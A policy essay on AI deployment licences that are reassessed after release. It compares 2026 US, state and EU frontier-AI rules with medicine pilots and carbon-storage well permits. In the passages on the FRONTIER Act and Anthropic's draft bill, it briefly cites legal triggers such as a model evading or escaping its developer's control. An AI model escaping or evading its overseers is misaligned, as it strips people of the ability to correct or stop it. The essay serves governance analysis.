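# AI deployment licences that are re-examined as systems and conditions change

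## What a deployment licence is and why it might be looked at again

A deployment licence is official permission, with conditions, to release an artificial intelligence (AI) model to users. Most proposals for such licences concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can do many different jobs, such as writing software, summarising a contract and answering a chemistry question, without being built specifically for any of them. Which models count as frontier changes as the technology advances, so laws need measurable criteria. Legislators have used the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue and the abilities that testers find.

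*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the making of a frontier model into three stages: gathering thousands of specialised chips, training the model on them, and deploying it, which means putting it to use. Some developers deploy a model through a website or an interface for other companies' software, and keep the model on computers they control. Others publish the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so that anyone can download and alter it. A developer can quickly change or withdraw a model on its own computers but cannot recall published weights, and any plan to revisit a licence has to account for this difference.

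Governments could license any of the stages. In Smith's illustration, Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it. A deployment licence can also affect training if the authority grants it only to developers who trained the model safely. Smith points out that it would still come too late to prevent some dangers, such as the theft of a model from a badly secured computing cluster before its developer applies.

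Registration, disclosure duties and voluntary testing are milder than a licence, which alone makes a release unlawful until the authority agrees to it. Suppose a developer finds, just before release, that its new model gives real help to someone trying to make a dangerous virus. Under a registration rule, the authority knows who the developer is and that the model exists, but the release goes ahead. A disclosure duty also requires the developer to publish or report the finding, and the authority can fine it for hiding the result, but the release still goes ahead. In a voluntary test, outsiders such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, may find the problem and press for a fix, but the developer decides what to do. Real schemes mix these instruments. Smith's version of licensing, for example, starts with registration and makes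 testing a condition.

### After the authority has said yes

A driving licence is an example of a permission that can change after it is granted. Suppose a doctor reports that a driver's sight is failing, and the licensing office reviews her case. This review is a reassessment, and the doctor's report is its trigger, an event that requires the office to review the case before the next scheduled date. The office may find nothing wrong and leave the licence unchanged, modify it by requiring her to wear glasses, suspend it until she has had an operation, or revoke it permanently. Separately, the licence has an expiry date, after which she may not drive unless she has renewed it.

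Expiry dates and review dates put the burden on different people. At a review date, the authority must look again at the permission, which stays valid in the meantime, so the holder can carry on if a busy office does nothing. At an expiry date, the permission lapses by itself, so delay hurts the holder. Many permit laws soften this with administrative continuance, a rule that keeps an expired permit in force while a timely renewal application waits for a decision. Under that rule, if the office is overworked, the old terms continue whether the permit has a review date or an expiry date.

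Permissions need a way to be re-examined because an approval rests on what the authority knew about one version of a system on one day. Systems change after approval. In *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025) discuss medical tools built on the kind of AI behind chatbots. They point out that fine-tuning (a further round of training on narrower data) can significantly alter a tool's risks, yet may pass through US clearance as a minor design change. A series of such changes can leave a device very different from the one that regulators first examined with care. The conditions of use change as well. Doctors use a tool on patients, or for purposes, that no reviewer considered, and falling prices bring in millions of users. People also learn more about the system itself. Smith thought it likely that many models would show new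 abilities and weaknesses after release, including ones that careful testing had missed.

### Ecologists and the second look

Planned reassessment is much older than the debate about AI, and ecologists did much to shape it. In *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*, Holling (1978) and eleven colleagues criticised the practice of designing a project first and then reviewing its environmental effects once. Among the "myths" they listed was the belief that a development programme is a fixed set of actions that needs little revision. They proposed adaptive management, in which managers monitor the effects of a decision and keep adjusting it. *Expect the Unexpected* (IIASA, 1979), the official summary from the institute that hosted the work, gives a Canadian example of what can happen without such adjustment. Insecticide saved forests and many jobs from an insect called the spruce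 budworm, but years of spraying left the forests more vulnerable to outbreaks, and by then the remaining options were few and costly.

Holling thought trial and error was safe only if someone survived to learn from the experiment, the experiment did not change the environment irreversibly, and the experimenter was able and willing to start again. His example was a nuclear plant, because engineers can test its parts until they fail but cannot do that with the whole plant. He added that money and prestige can make a mistake irreversible in practice even when it is physically reversible. Both warnings apply to AI. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot start again, and one that has built a business on a hosted model can but will fight a regulator that asks it to.

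The record of adaptive management since 1978 is poor. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, found 1,336 articles on the subject in the ecological literature. Only 61 claimed to put it into practice, and they covered 54 projects, 13 of which had published monitoring data. Some agencies no doubt manage adaptively without writing it up, but it is hard to believe there are enough of them to explain so large a difference.

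Johnson and Pine, in *Governing for Learning*, blame institutions more than science when adaptive programmes fail. In the failure they describe, managers label a programme adaptive, but nobody writes down the rival hypotheses, the monitoring budget is too small, and nobody sets a rule in advance for what will change if the results come out differently. Years later the managers have learned nothing from the data they collected. As a success, Johnson and Pine cite the US rules for duck and goose hunting, which officials have set since 1995 by updating competing models of the bird population every year.

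They would reserve adaptive management for decisions that recur and exclude problems where the uncertainty is "deep", meaning that people do not know what they do not know. Frontier AI is arguably one of those problems. I think the objection applies less to a reassessed licence than to adaptive management proper, because a regulator can re-examine a licence without experimenting on the licensed system. The regulator still needs a rule that ties findings to consequences.

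Craig and Ruhl (2014) argue that American administrative law, by requiring final decisions, has needlessly restricted agencies that want to keep adjusting. They propose a separate procedural track only for the minority of decisions that suit adaptive management.

### Planned adaptation in risk regulation

In health and safety regulation, the same idea is called "planned adaptation". McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, reserve the term for programmes with an advance commitment to re-evaluate the policy from scratch and a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that re-evaluation. Of the 32 US federal initiatives they collected because they looked promising, five met both conditions. Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Elsewhere, agencies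 had changed rules without gathering new evidence, or gathered evidence and changed nothing. The highway safety agency, for instance, published a series of studies on the effects of its old rules, but its staff knew of no rule that had changed as a result.

Most of the five programmes concern general standards, such as limits on air pollution or recommended intakes of vitamins. Aircraft and medicines come closer to licensing, because an authority approves a particular product. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, and the separate National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident. Accidents prompt its reviews, so they follow no fixed schedule. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors had failed in flight on some DC-10 aircraft and critics charged that the FAA had resisted the board's advice. The board has since issued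 well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the authorities have carried out more than 80% of them.

Drug safety monitoring worked less well. A clinical trial follows a fairly small group of fairly healthy adults, so a drug is tested more widely only when the public starts taking it. For years the US system depended on busy doctors to notice harm at that stage. A doctor had to suspect the drug, doubt her own choice of treatment and take the time to file a report. Reformers called for a full review of each new drug after five years on the market, but only once the painkiller Vioxx had made headlines for its serious side effects.

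In all five programmes, the people who reassess the evidence work apart from those who decide whether to change the rule. McCray and colleagues also noticed that the push for planned adaptation came from outside the agencies, often from Congress. Officials had reasons to resist, some of them reasonable. A rule that everyone expects to soften is hard to enforce, a regulator who changes course looks weak, and some officials said they did not have the capacity to re-examine old rules while still writing new ones. Regulated companies may resist too, since McCray and colleagues suspect that many prefer a poor but stable rule to a better one that keeps changing.

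The idea still spread, and in January 2016 it was the subject of a two-day international conference. The programme, included in IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), covered topics from natural hazards and self-driving cars to synthetic biology.

### The European medicines pilot

Medicines regulators went furthest towards a licence designed to change. In *Adaptive licensing* (2012), Eichler and colleagues objected that conventional approval is a yes-or-no decision, after which everybody suddenly presumes an experimental treatment is safe and effective. They proposed that the authority first approve a drug for a limited group of patients, then widen or narrow the licence as the company gathers more evidence, several times if necessary.

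Under the proposal, regulators accept smaller studies at the start in return for more evidence later. In *From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways*, Eichler, Baird and colleagues (2015) argued that regulators once had good reason to demand strong proof before approval, because they had little power over a drug afterwards. New legal powers, patient registries and electronic medical records, they argued, had weakened that reason. They insisted that expected benefits must still outweigh expected risks at every step, and that only the uncertainty around the estimates may be greater. Sceptics among the bodies that assess the value of medicines saw the proposal as an unjustified retreat from tested methods. An AI regulator could reassess models after release without relaxing the entry test.

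The European Medicines Agency (EMA) began testing the idea in March 2014 under the name adaptive pathways. Companies could enter medicines already in development if they planned to start with a small group of patients and widen from there, and if they accepted an evidence-gathering plan that would become legally binding once the medicine was licensed. EMA's *Adaptive pathways* reports that companies submitted 62 applications, and the agency chose 18 for in-depth meetings. Seven went on to formal scientific advice. EMA judged most of the proposals unsuitable and advised the companies to take the traditional route.

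Critics focused on the evidence that was to be gathered later, which was the weak part of the arrangement. *Adaptive pathways* (Medical Xpress, 2016) reports a complaint from IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medicines, that neither EMA nor industry had a plan for using data from everyday care. A joint statement from ISDB (2016), a society of independent drug bulletins, and two allied groups called the pilot "clearly a failure", and doubly so if commercial secrecy explained the thin public reporting. Pink Sheet's *Bayer’s Adaptive Pathways Experience* records that even Bayer, a participant, found the process "disappointing", though it also spoke of valuable lessons.

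*Biomodifying the ‘natural’* (Mourby, Bell and colleagues, 2022) reports two further complaints. Some thought EMA was exceeding its mandate, because the European Parliament had earlier refused to widen the existing conditional licence. The pilot had also left out payers, who found it hard to agree a price while the evidence was still changing. Contracts that tie payment to results might have solved the pricing problem, but *Managed Entry Agreements for Pharmaceuticals in the Context of Adaptive Pathways* (Bouvy, Sapede and Garner, 2018) found that they were uncommon between 2006 and 2016, even for medicines with a conditional licence.

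EMA ended the pilot in 2016 and folded the approach into its existing advice procedures. Only seven medicines reached formal advice, so the pilot could show little about how patients fare under a stepwise licence. It did show how hard it is for a company, a regulator and a payer to agree beforehand on what evidence will count. Older, simpler tools are still in use. The EU's conditional licence, introduced in 2006, is valid for one year at a time while the company finishes its studies. A licence for exceptional circumstances, where full data will never exist, is reviewed every year. PRIME, a separate EMA scheme, has given early support to priority medicines since 2016, and Cunningham (2026) reports in *Continuous evolution of the PRIME scheme* that applications have risen since 2022.

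### Why environmental permits

US environmental permits are a good place to look when deciding whether a licence for a frontier model should come with triggers, review dates and monitoring, and which of these still work when the regulator is short of staff and time. Officials have used all three for a long time, seldom with enough people. For example, Class VI permits cover wells that inject carbon dioxide underground for permanent storage. At least every five years, the operator must recalculate the area in which injection could endanger drinking water.

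Congress ordered the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its national air quality standards every five years. McCray and colleagues found that the agency had missed that schedule and had begun several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed. The late reviews were still useful. The EPA tightened some standards and relaxed others, and its rules on airborne particles moved from visible smoke to the much smaller particles that later studies linked most strongly to illness. A model licence is less like a national air standard than like a permit for a single carbon dioxide storage well, which has one operator and a hazard that the operator must keep measuring. But carbon dioxide moves through rock over decades, while developers replace their best models within months, so a review cycle that suits a well could span several generations of AI.

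## AI release rules in 2026 and what they require after release

As of early December 2026, a developer can lawfully release a frontier model in the United States or the European Union without a deployment licence. Both have milder rules, and members of Congress have proposed stricter ones. In June the US government kept models from two companies off general release, even though it had no licensing law. How closely each of these resembles a licence that officials re-examine depends on who can stop a release, what the developer must do afterwards, and when anyone must review the model again.

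### The early licensing proposals

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI work and be able to revoke licences. That September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a legislative framework in which an independent body would issue licences.

The most influential academic proposal came from Markus Anderljung and colleagues in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They wanted governments to set safety standards for frontier models, require developers to register and report, and enforce the standards, which could be done through deployment licences. The standards would still apply after release. A developer that learned something significant about its model's abilities would itself repeat the risk assessment and update its safeguards.

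In *A Narrow Path* (2024), ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, proposed separate licences for running a large computing cluster, training a model above a certain size, and putting a trained model to a new use. The regulator would have reviewed models most often under the licence for new uses, because a developer that wanted to extend an approved model's abilities would have had to apply again.

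### The June 2026 order and the models held back

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of it deals with defending government computers. Section 3, which covers the release of frontier models, gave the Treasury and the departments of War and Homeland Security 60 days to set up two things.

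One was a classified set of tests of a model's hacking abilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it. The other was a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the general public may wait longer.

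Section 3 does not address the period after release. It sets no review date and does not require the developer to report what users later do with the model. Its tests also cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. CAISI has no named role, although the departments must consult its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, among other bodies.

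Section 3 of the order ends with a statement that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as authority for holding a model back. This is weaker than a ban on licensing, because the order leaves intact any powers their departments have under other laws.

The Commerce Department used such a power ten days later, on 12 June, when it applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to both. Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos was unusually capable at hacking. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026).

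OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June, while the Anthropic models were still unavailable. It gave access only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government, and said officials had asked for this. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved the broad launch. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it.

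The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, with a framework that is voluntary "in name only". The strongest evidence is the Anthropic case, where the company had no choice. The OpenAI case is less clear. The think tank infers that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, which is plausible, but OpenAI described only a request. The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Its main complaint is that officials acted in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress.

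If this is a licence, it has no visible conditions. The government re-examined both companies' models, within 18 days for Anthropic's and 12 for OpenAI's, and changed its mind each time. But no public rule shows what the developers had to prove, whether restrictions could return, or what would bring them back. A developer planning its next release can learn little from either decision.

### The FRONTIER Act

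The most detailed proposal in Congress is a House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), numbered H.R. 9925 (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Ripon Advance, 2026). Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with two other Republicans and three Democrats (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In June, he and Democrat Lori Trahan had released a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (Future of Privacy Forum) compared with state laws.

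The bill applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. The thresholds for a "very large" developer, which has the heaviest duties, are $5 billion and $10 billion.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review these thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. One factor in the review is progress in algorithms, which lets developers reach the same ability with less computing power. Such progress is a reason to lower the computing threshold, but the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress to do that.

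The bill would not require approval before a release. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model by emergency order, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and each final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding on the current facts. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of a few things, such as helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

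#### What developers would do after release

A large developer would write and publish a safety framework setting out how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. It would have to follow the framework, review it every year, and publicly justify any significant change within 30 days. With each new or substantially modified model, it would publish a report on the risks it assessed. It would also send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. It would report critical safety incidents, including the theft of a model's weights and the loss of control over a model, within 72 hours.

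Every year an outside auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework. Because a company can fully comply with a weak framework, very large developers would also hire an independent verification organisation, or verifier, to judge whether the framework and their other safeguards are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. European medicines regulators set themselves a similar test, though they had clinical trials to base it on.

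Verifiers would report at least every six months, and the Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an accident or a substantial modification. Verifiers would also have to act between reports if they concluded that an earlier finding no longer held, for example because a May update gave a model hacking abilities that the verifier had not considered when it accepted the company's safeguards in March. The verifier would have seven days from reaching that conclusion to tell the Under Secretary and the company. The company would have seven days to explain what it will do, and the verifier another seven to judge whether that is enough. The Under Secretary would receive the company's response and the verifier's opinion within 28 days of the verifier's conclusion. If the verifier thought the danger was imminent, it would have to alert the Secretary within 72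 hours.

This is the most thorough reassessment in any American proposal. Its weak point is what happens on day 29, because the company must describe how it is dealing with the recommended fixes but the bill does not itself require the company to make them. Penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day apply to failures such as refusing access to a verifier or missing a report. Regulations are supposed to settle when corrective action becomes mandatory. Unless those regulations are strong, officials could read a critical report or declare an emergency, but they would have no ordinary power to change the terms on which a particular model stays available.

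#### Two things that resemble a licence

The bill would make it unlawful for a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The developer would have to renew the statement every year, much like a licence with an expiry date, but it would give the Under Secretary only the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, and no information about the model. The bill gives no safety grounds for rejecting a statement.

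The bill would require no licence for models, but it would require one for the verifiers who check them. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence in certain cases, for example if new technology had made its methods obsolete. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke it if a model the verifier approved had failed the bill's safety test, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer ignored. Revocation matters because the bill would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm.

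The timetable is slow by industry standards. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the rules for verifiers. Very large developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first one with spare capacity being licensed, and the first report could come up to six months later. If officials used all 180 days and then licensed a verifier immediately, the first compulsory report could arrive about two years after the bill became law.

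*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority as "narrow", but the bill would displace state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, objects that the bill also drops the whistleblower protections of the June draft. An employee could report an incident to the Under Secretary confidentially, but the bill would not protect that employee's job. The lack of job protection affects reassessment because employees are often the first to learn that a released model behaves differently from its published description.

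Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reported. The provisions described here come from the July text, so some may have changed. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

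### The Senate draft and Anthropic's bill

Senate majority leader John Thune, Republican committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a September Reuters report on its terms, when the negotiators had published no text. Under those terms, developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

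A power to block a release for being unsafe goes further than the FRONTIER Act, which requires the danger to be imminent. Much less is known about what would happen after a release. Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) that the senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps. If the secretary could ask at any time, this would allow reassessment on demand but not guarantee it, since a busy or unwilling secretary could never ask.

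By 29 September the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz told them that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, between the election and the new Congress. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on an AI bill of their own. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, set out six principles for legislation and executive action in *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026).

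Anthropic, whose models the government had restricted in June, confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating its own draft bill. The draft would let the government block a model only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds closely match those in California's law and the FRONTIER Act.

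Anthropic's draft differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in who decides whether to suspend a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, the Secretary of Commerce issues the order, and the developer can contest it afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and only the judge could suspend the model. This guards against a politically motivated shutdown, a reasonable worry after the secrecy of the summer. But the department would need evidence that could persuade a court before it could stop a model, and such evidence is difficult to get when the danger is new and the developer knows the model best.

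Outside evaluators from a Commerce Department registry could assess the laboratories. The laboratories could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent threat would have to inform the department within 72 hours. The News International's account of the draft mentions no review dates. It says that reporters considered the thresholds high and that a company the law would regulate had written the draft. Anthropic called the policies "sensible" and said the bill was consistent with its own published Advanced AI Framework.

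The 50-person and $1 billion figures would be too high as triggers for reassessment, though they may suit an emergency power. A regulator that wants to learn from a released model needs to examine it after smaller problems, such as a rise in successful fraud or a safeguard that users have learned to bypass.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have acted ahead of Congress. California's law, SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. Much of the FRONTIER Act's disclosure section follows it closely. Under SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and justify significant changes within 30 days. It must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert the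 authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

This California law does not let officials stop a release or require them to re-examine a model. The company carries out the yearly review, which covers its own framework. A developer could leave a model unchanged on the market for three years, review its framework every January, and never reassess the model itself.

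New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have given the state legal grounds to stop a release, though the developer would still have judged the risk first. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

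Illinois legislators passed a frontier model safety bill, SB 315, shortly before the federal discussion draft appeared in June. *Congress moves at tech pace* lists it, along with the California and New York laws, among those the FRONTIER Act would override.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act does not require approval before release either, but it imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

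Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. EU officials can therefore require a specific fix to a specific model without first finding that a catastrophe is imminent, an intermediate power that the FRONTIER Act largely lacks.

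A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model by the time of release, arguing that the remaining risks are acceptable. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. This is close to the advance rule that Johnson and Pine found missing from failed adaptive programmes, since the company commits beforehand to what would change its assessment.

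The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously weakened the argument. The code's examples include a serious incident, a change in how people use the model, and a gain in ability from further training or new tools. If the company makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before users get the changed model.

A company must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this if a model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. The second exemption makes sense for an industry that replaces its models so often, but the older model may stay in use long after its successor arrives. The exemption for an unchanged model is harder to defend, because its users may have changed or outsiders may have found new ways around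 its safeguards. The company must still update the report after such events, so it should catch them if it is paying attention.

The developer does the re-examining in all of these cases. The AI Office receives the update and may investigate, but the code sets no deadline for it to respond, and the old version of the model stays available if the Office does nothing.

### Which rules contain a real reassessment

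A reassessment is real only if someone other than the developer has a duty to re-examine a released model and the findings can change the terms on which it stays available. The FRONTIER Act would create this duty but provides little power to act on the findings outside an emergency. EU officials have that power but are not required to use it by any set date. The table applies the same test to the other rules and proposals.

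| Rule or proposal | Who can stop a release | What the developer does afterwards | When anyone looks again | Real reassessment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (in force; framework unpublished) | Nobody, under section 3 | Nothing | No provision | No |
| Export controls of June 2026 (lifted) | Commerce Department | No public conditions | When officials choose | Only at officials' discretion |
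| FRONTIER Act, July text (not passed) | Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent | Reports incidents, hires auditors and verifiers | Every six months, and when a verifier's finding no longer holds | Partly: strong duty, weak ordinary powers |
| Senate draft (stalled in September) | Federal government, subject to court challenge | Meets a duty of care | Perhaps when the commerce secretary asks for proof | Unclear without a text |
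| Anthropic's draft (circulating in October) | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | May undergo outside evaluation | No review dates reported | No, apart from the emergency power |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Nobody | Reports incidents, updates its framework | Yearly, by the developer, and only at the framework | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nobody | Much as in California, with faster incident reports | Much as in California | No |
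| EU AI Act and code of practice (in force; code voluntary) | European Commission, after release | Reports incidents, updates its model reports | Every six months for the most capable models, and after major changes, by the developer | Partly: real powers, no duty on officials to respond |

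## How a Class VI carbon storage permit is issued and re-examined

On paper, the Class VI permit passes the test that most of these AI rules fail. EPA must re-examine each permit for an underground carbon dioxide well at least once every five years, and it can then change the conditions or end the permit. States with primacy, which EPA has authorised to issue and enforce the permits themselves, have the same duty. The company that runs the well must separately check the prediction behind its permit against what it has measured since.

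### Why the rule starts from a prediction

EPA wrote the Class VI rule in 2010 for wells that pump carbon dioxide, captured at places such as ethanol plants, into porous rock deep underground. Operators first compress the carbon dioxide into a supercritical fluid, a state between gas and liquid. A layer of denser rock above, called the confining zone, has to keep it there permanently.

Carbon dioxide is hard to store safely underground for several reasons, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Implementation of the Underground Injection Control Class VI* (2025). The quantities are large, and the carbon dioxide is buoyant and mobile, so it rises and spreads through the rock. It becomes corrosive when it meets water and can then damage the well. It may also carry impurities. Half the US population relies on groundwater, which the carbon dioxide could reach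 through an old oil or gas well that runs through the confining zone.

The salty water already in the rock is also a hazard. Injection can raise the underground pressure enough to push this brine up an old well and into an aquifer that the carbon dioxide never reaches. An operator therefore has to predict the movement of both the plume, which is the injected carbon dioxide, and the pressure front, which is the outer edge of the dangerous rise in pressure. Together they determine the area of review, the region where injection could endanger drinking water.

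The operator of a carbon storage site cannot see the carbon dioxide it injects underground, and it learns much of what it needs to know about the rock only by drilling and injecting. *Criteria and Standards Applicable to Class VI Wells* (eCFR, 2010) requires the operator to build a computer model of the site. The model must track the plume of carbon dioxide and the brine it displaces from the first day of injection until they stop moving, the pressure is no longer dangerous, or a period set by the authority ends. Because the first version of the model rests on incomplete data, the operator must keep comparing it with measurements and correct it when they disagree.

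The oldest permits of this kind belong to Archer-Daniels-Midland (ADM), a food and ethanol company, for two wells at Decatur, Illinois. For the second well, ADM modelled a block of rock 40 miles square, divided into just over three million cells. It simulated three years of injection at the first well, five at the second and the 50 years after injection. EPA's *Area of Review and Corrective Action Plan* (2021), which is part of the permit, puts the resulting area at 34.17 square miles, containing 1,065 wells. Most were water wells, generally less than 200 feet deep. Only four reached the storage rock, more than 5,500 feet down, and all were part of the storage projects, so ADM had no old wells to repair before it started.

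The boundary depends on assumptions as well as geology. To locate the pressure front, ADM had to estimate how much extra pressure would lift brine up an open hole to the lowest source of drinking water. A formula from EPA's draft guidance gave 171 pounds per square inch. A published alternative, which makes its own assumptions about the fluid already in the hole, gave about 62. A lower threshold means a larger area of review, so EPA needs staff who can judge which method suits the site.

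### From application to permission to inject

ADM applied for the second well's permit in July 2011. An application contains maps, rock data, a list of every well in the area that reaches the injection or confining zone, the chemistry of the groundwater before injection, and the planned injection rates and pressures. It also contains the computer model, proof that the company can pay for repairs and closure, and plans for running the site.

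EPA first checks that the application is complete, which it is supposed to do within 30 days. If anything is missing, it sends the applicant a notice of deficiency. A complete application goes to technical review, in which EPA staff and outside experts examine the geology, the model and the well design. They can ask for more information, and the applicant normally has 30 days to reply. If the project looks suitable, EPA writes a draft permit and invites the public to comment.

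According to a timeline that ADM presented, EPA issued the draft permit for the Decatur wells in April 2014, held a public hearing on 21 May and closed the comment period ten days later. It issued the final permit for the second well in December.

That permit allowed ADM to build the well but not to use it. The rule requires a second decision, which EPA calls an Authorization to Inject, after the operator has drilled the well and tested the rock around it. Before deciding, the authority must consider the results of the rock tests, a final area of review that uses the new data, proof that the well does not leak, and the state of repairs to any old wells nearby. It must also consider any changes to the operator's plans that the results make necessary.

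At Decatur, tests in the new well gave ADM and EPA new information before the second decision. The results led ADM to divide the storage rock into five types instead of the three in its earlier model, and to recalculate how easily fluid would pass through each. The tests also identified the best depth for injection. ADM ruled out the uppermost part of the storage rock, although it was porous enough to use, because it was too close to the confining zone. One test of how much pressure the rock could take before cracking gave partly inconclusive results. EPA still allowed injection but added precautions for its start, and ADM agreed to review pressure and earthquake data every month for the first six months.

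In November 2016, EPA proposed updating the permit to match and reopened only the changed conditions to public comment (EPA, 2016). EPA put 446 documents in the record for this modification, including model files so large that staff kept some on a separate electronic system (EPA, 2017). The modified permit took effect in April 2017, and injection began that year.

The second decision is well timed, since the regulator has much better evidence than it had on the application and no carbon dioxide has yet gone into the ground. But the regulator is less free than it looks, because the company has already paid for a well. Holling warned that spending money can make a mistake irreversible in practice, which may help to explain why EPA responded to a doubtful test result with extra monitoring. EPA still grants permits in two steps. In 2026 it approved a well for the company Marquis in Putnam County,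 Illinois, and described the permit as allowing Marquis to construct a well that could take up to 1.5 million tonnes a year for six years.

### The applicant's plans become the conditions

Much of a Class VI permit is the applicant's own work. The company proposes five plans:

- how it will predict and recalculate the area of review, and repair old wells inside it;
- what it will test and monitor;
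- how it will plug the well when injection ends;
- how it will look after the site afterwards and close it;
- what it will do in an emergency.

EPA reviews the plans, asks for changes and then attaches the revised plans to the permit. EPA's *Final Modified UIC Permit IL-115-6A-0001* (2017), the Decatur permit, includes all five plans as attachments, along with construction details and the financial arrangements. The monitoring plan is 30 pages long.

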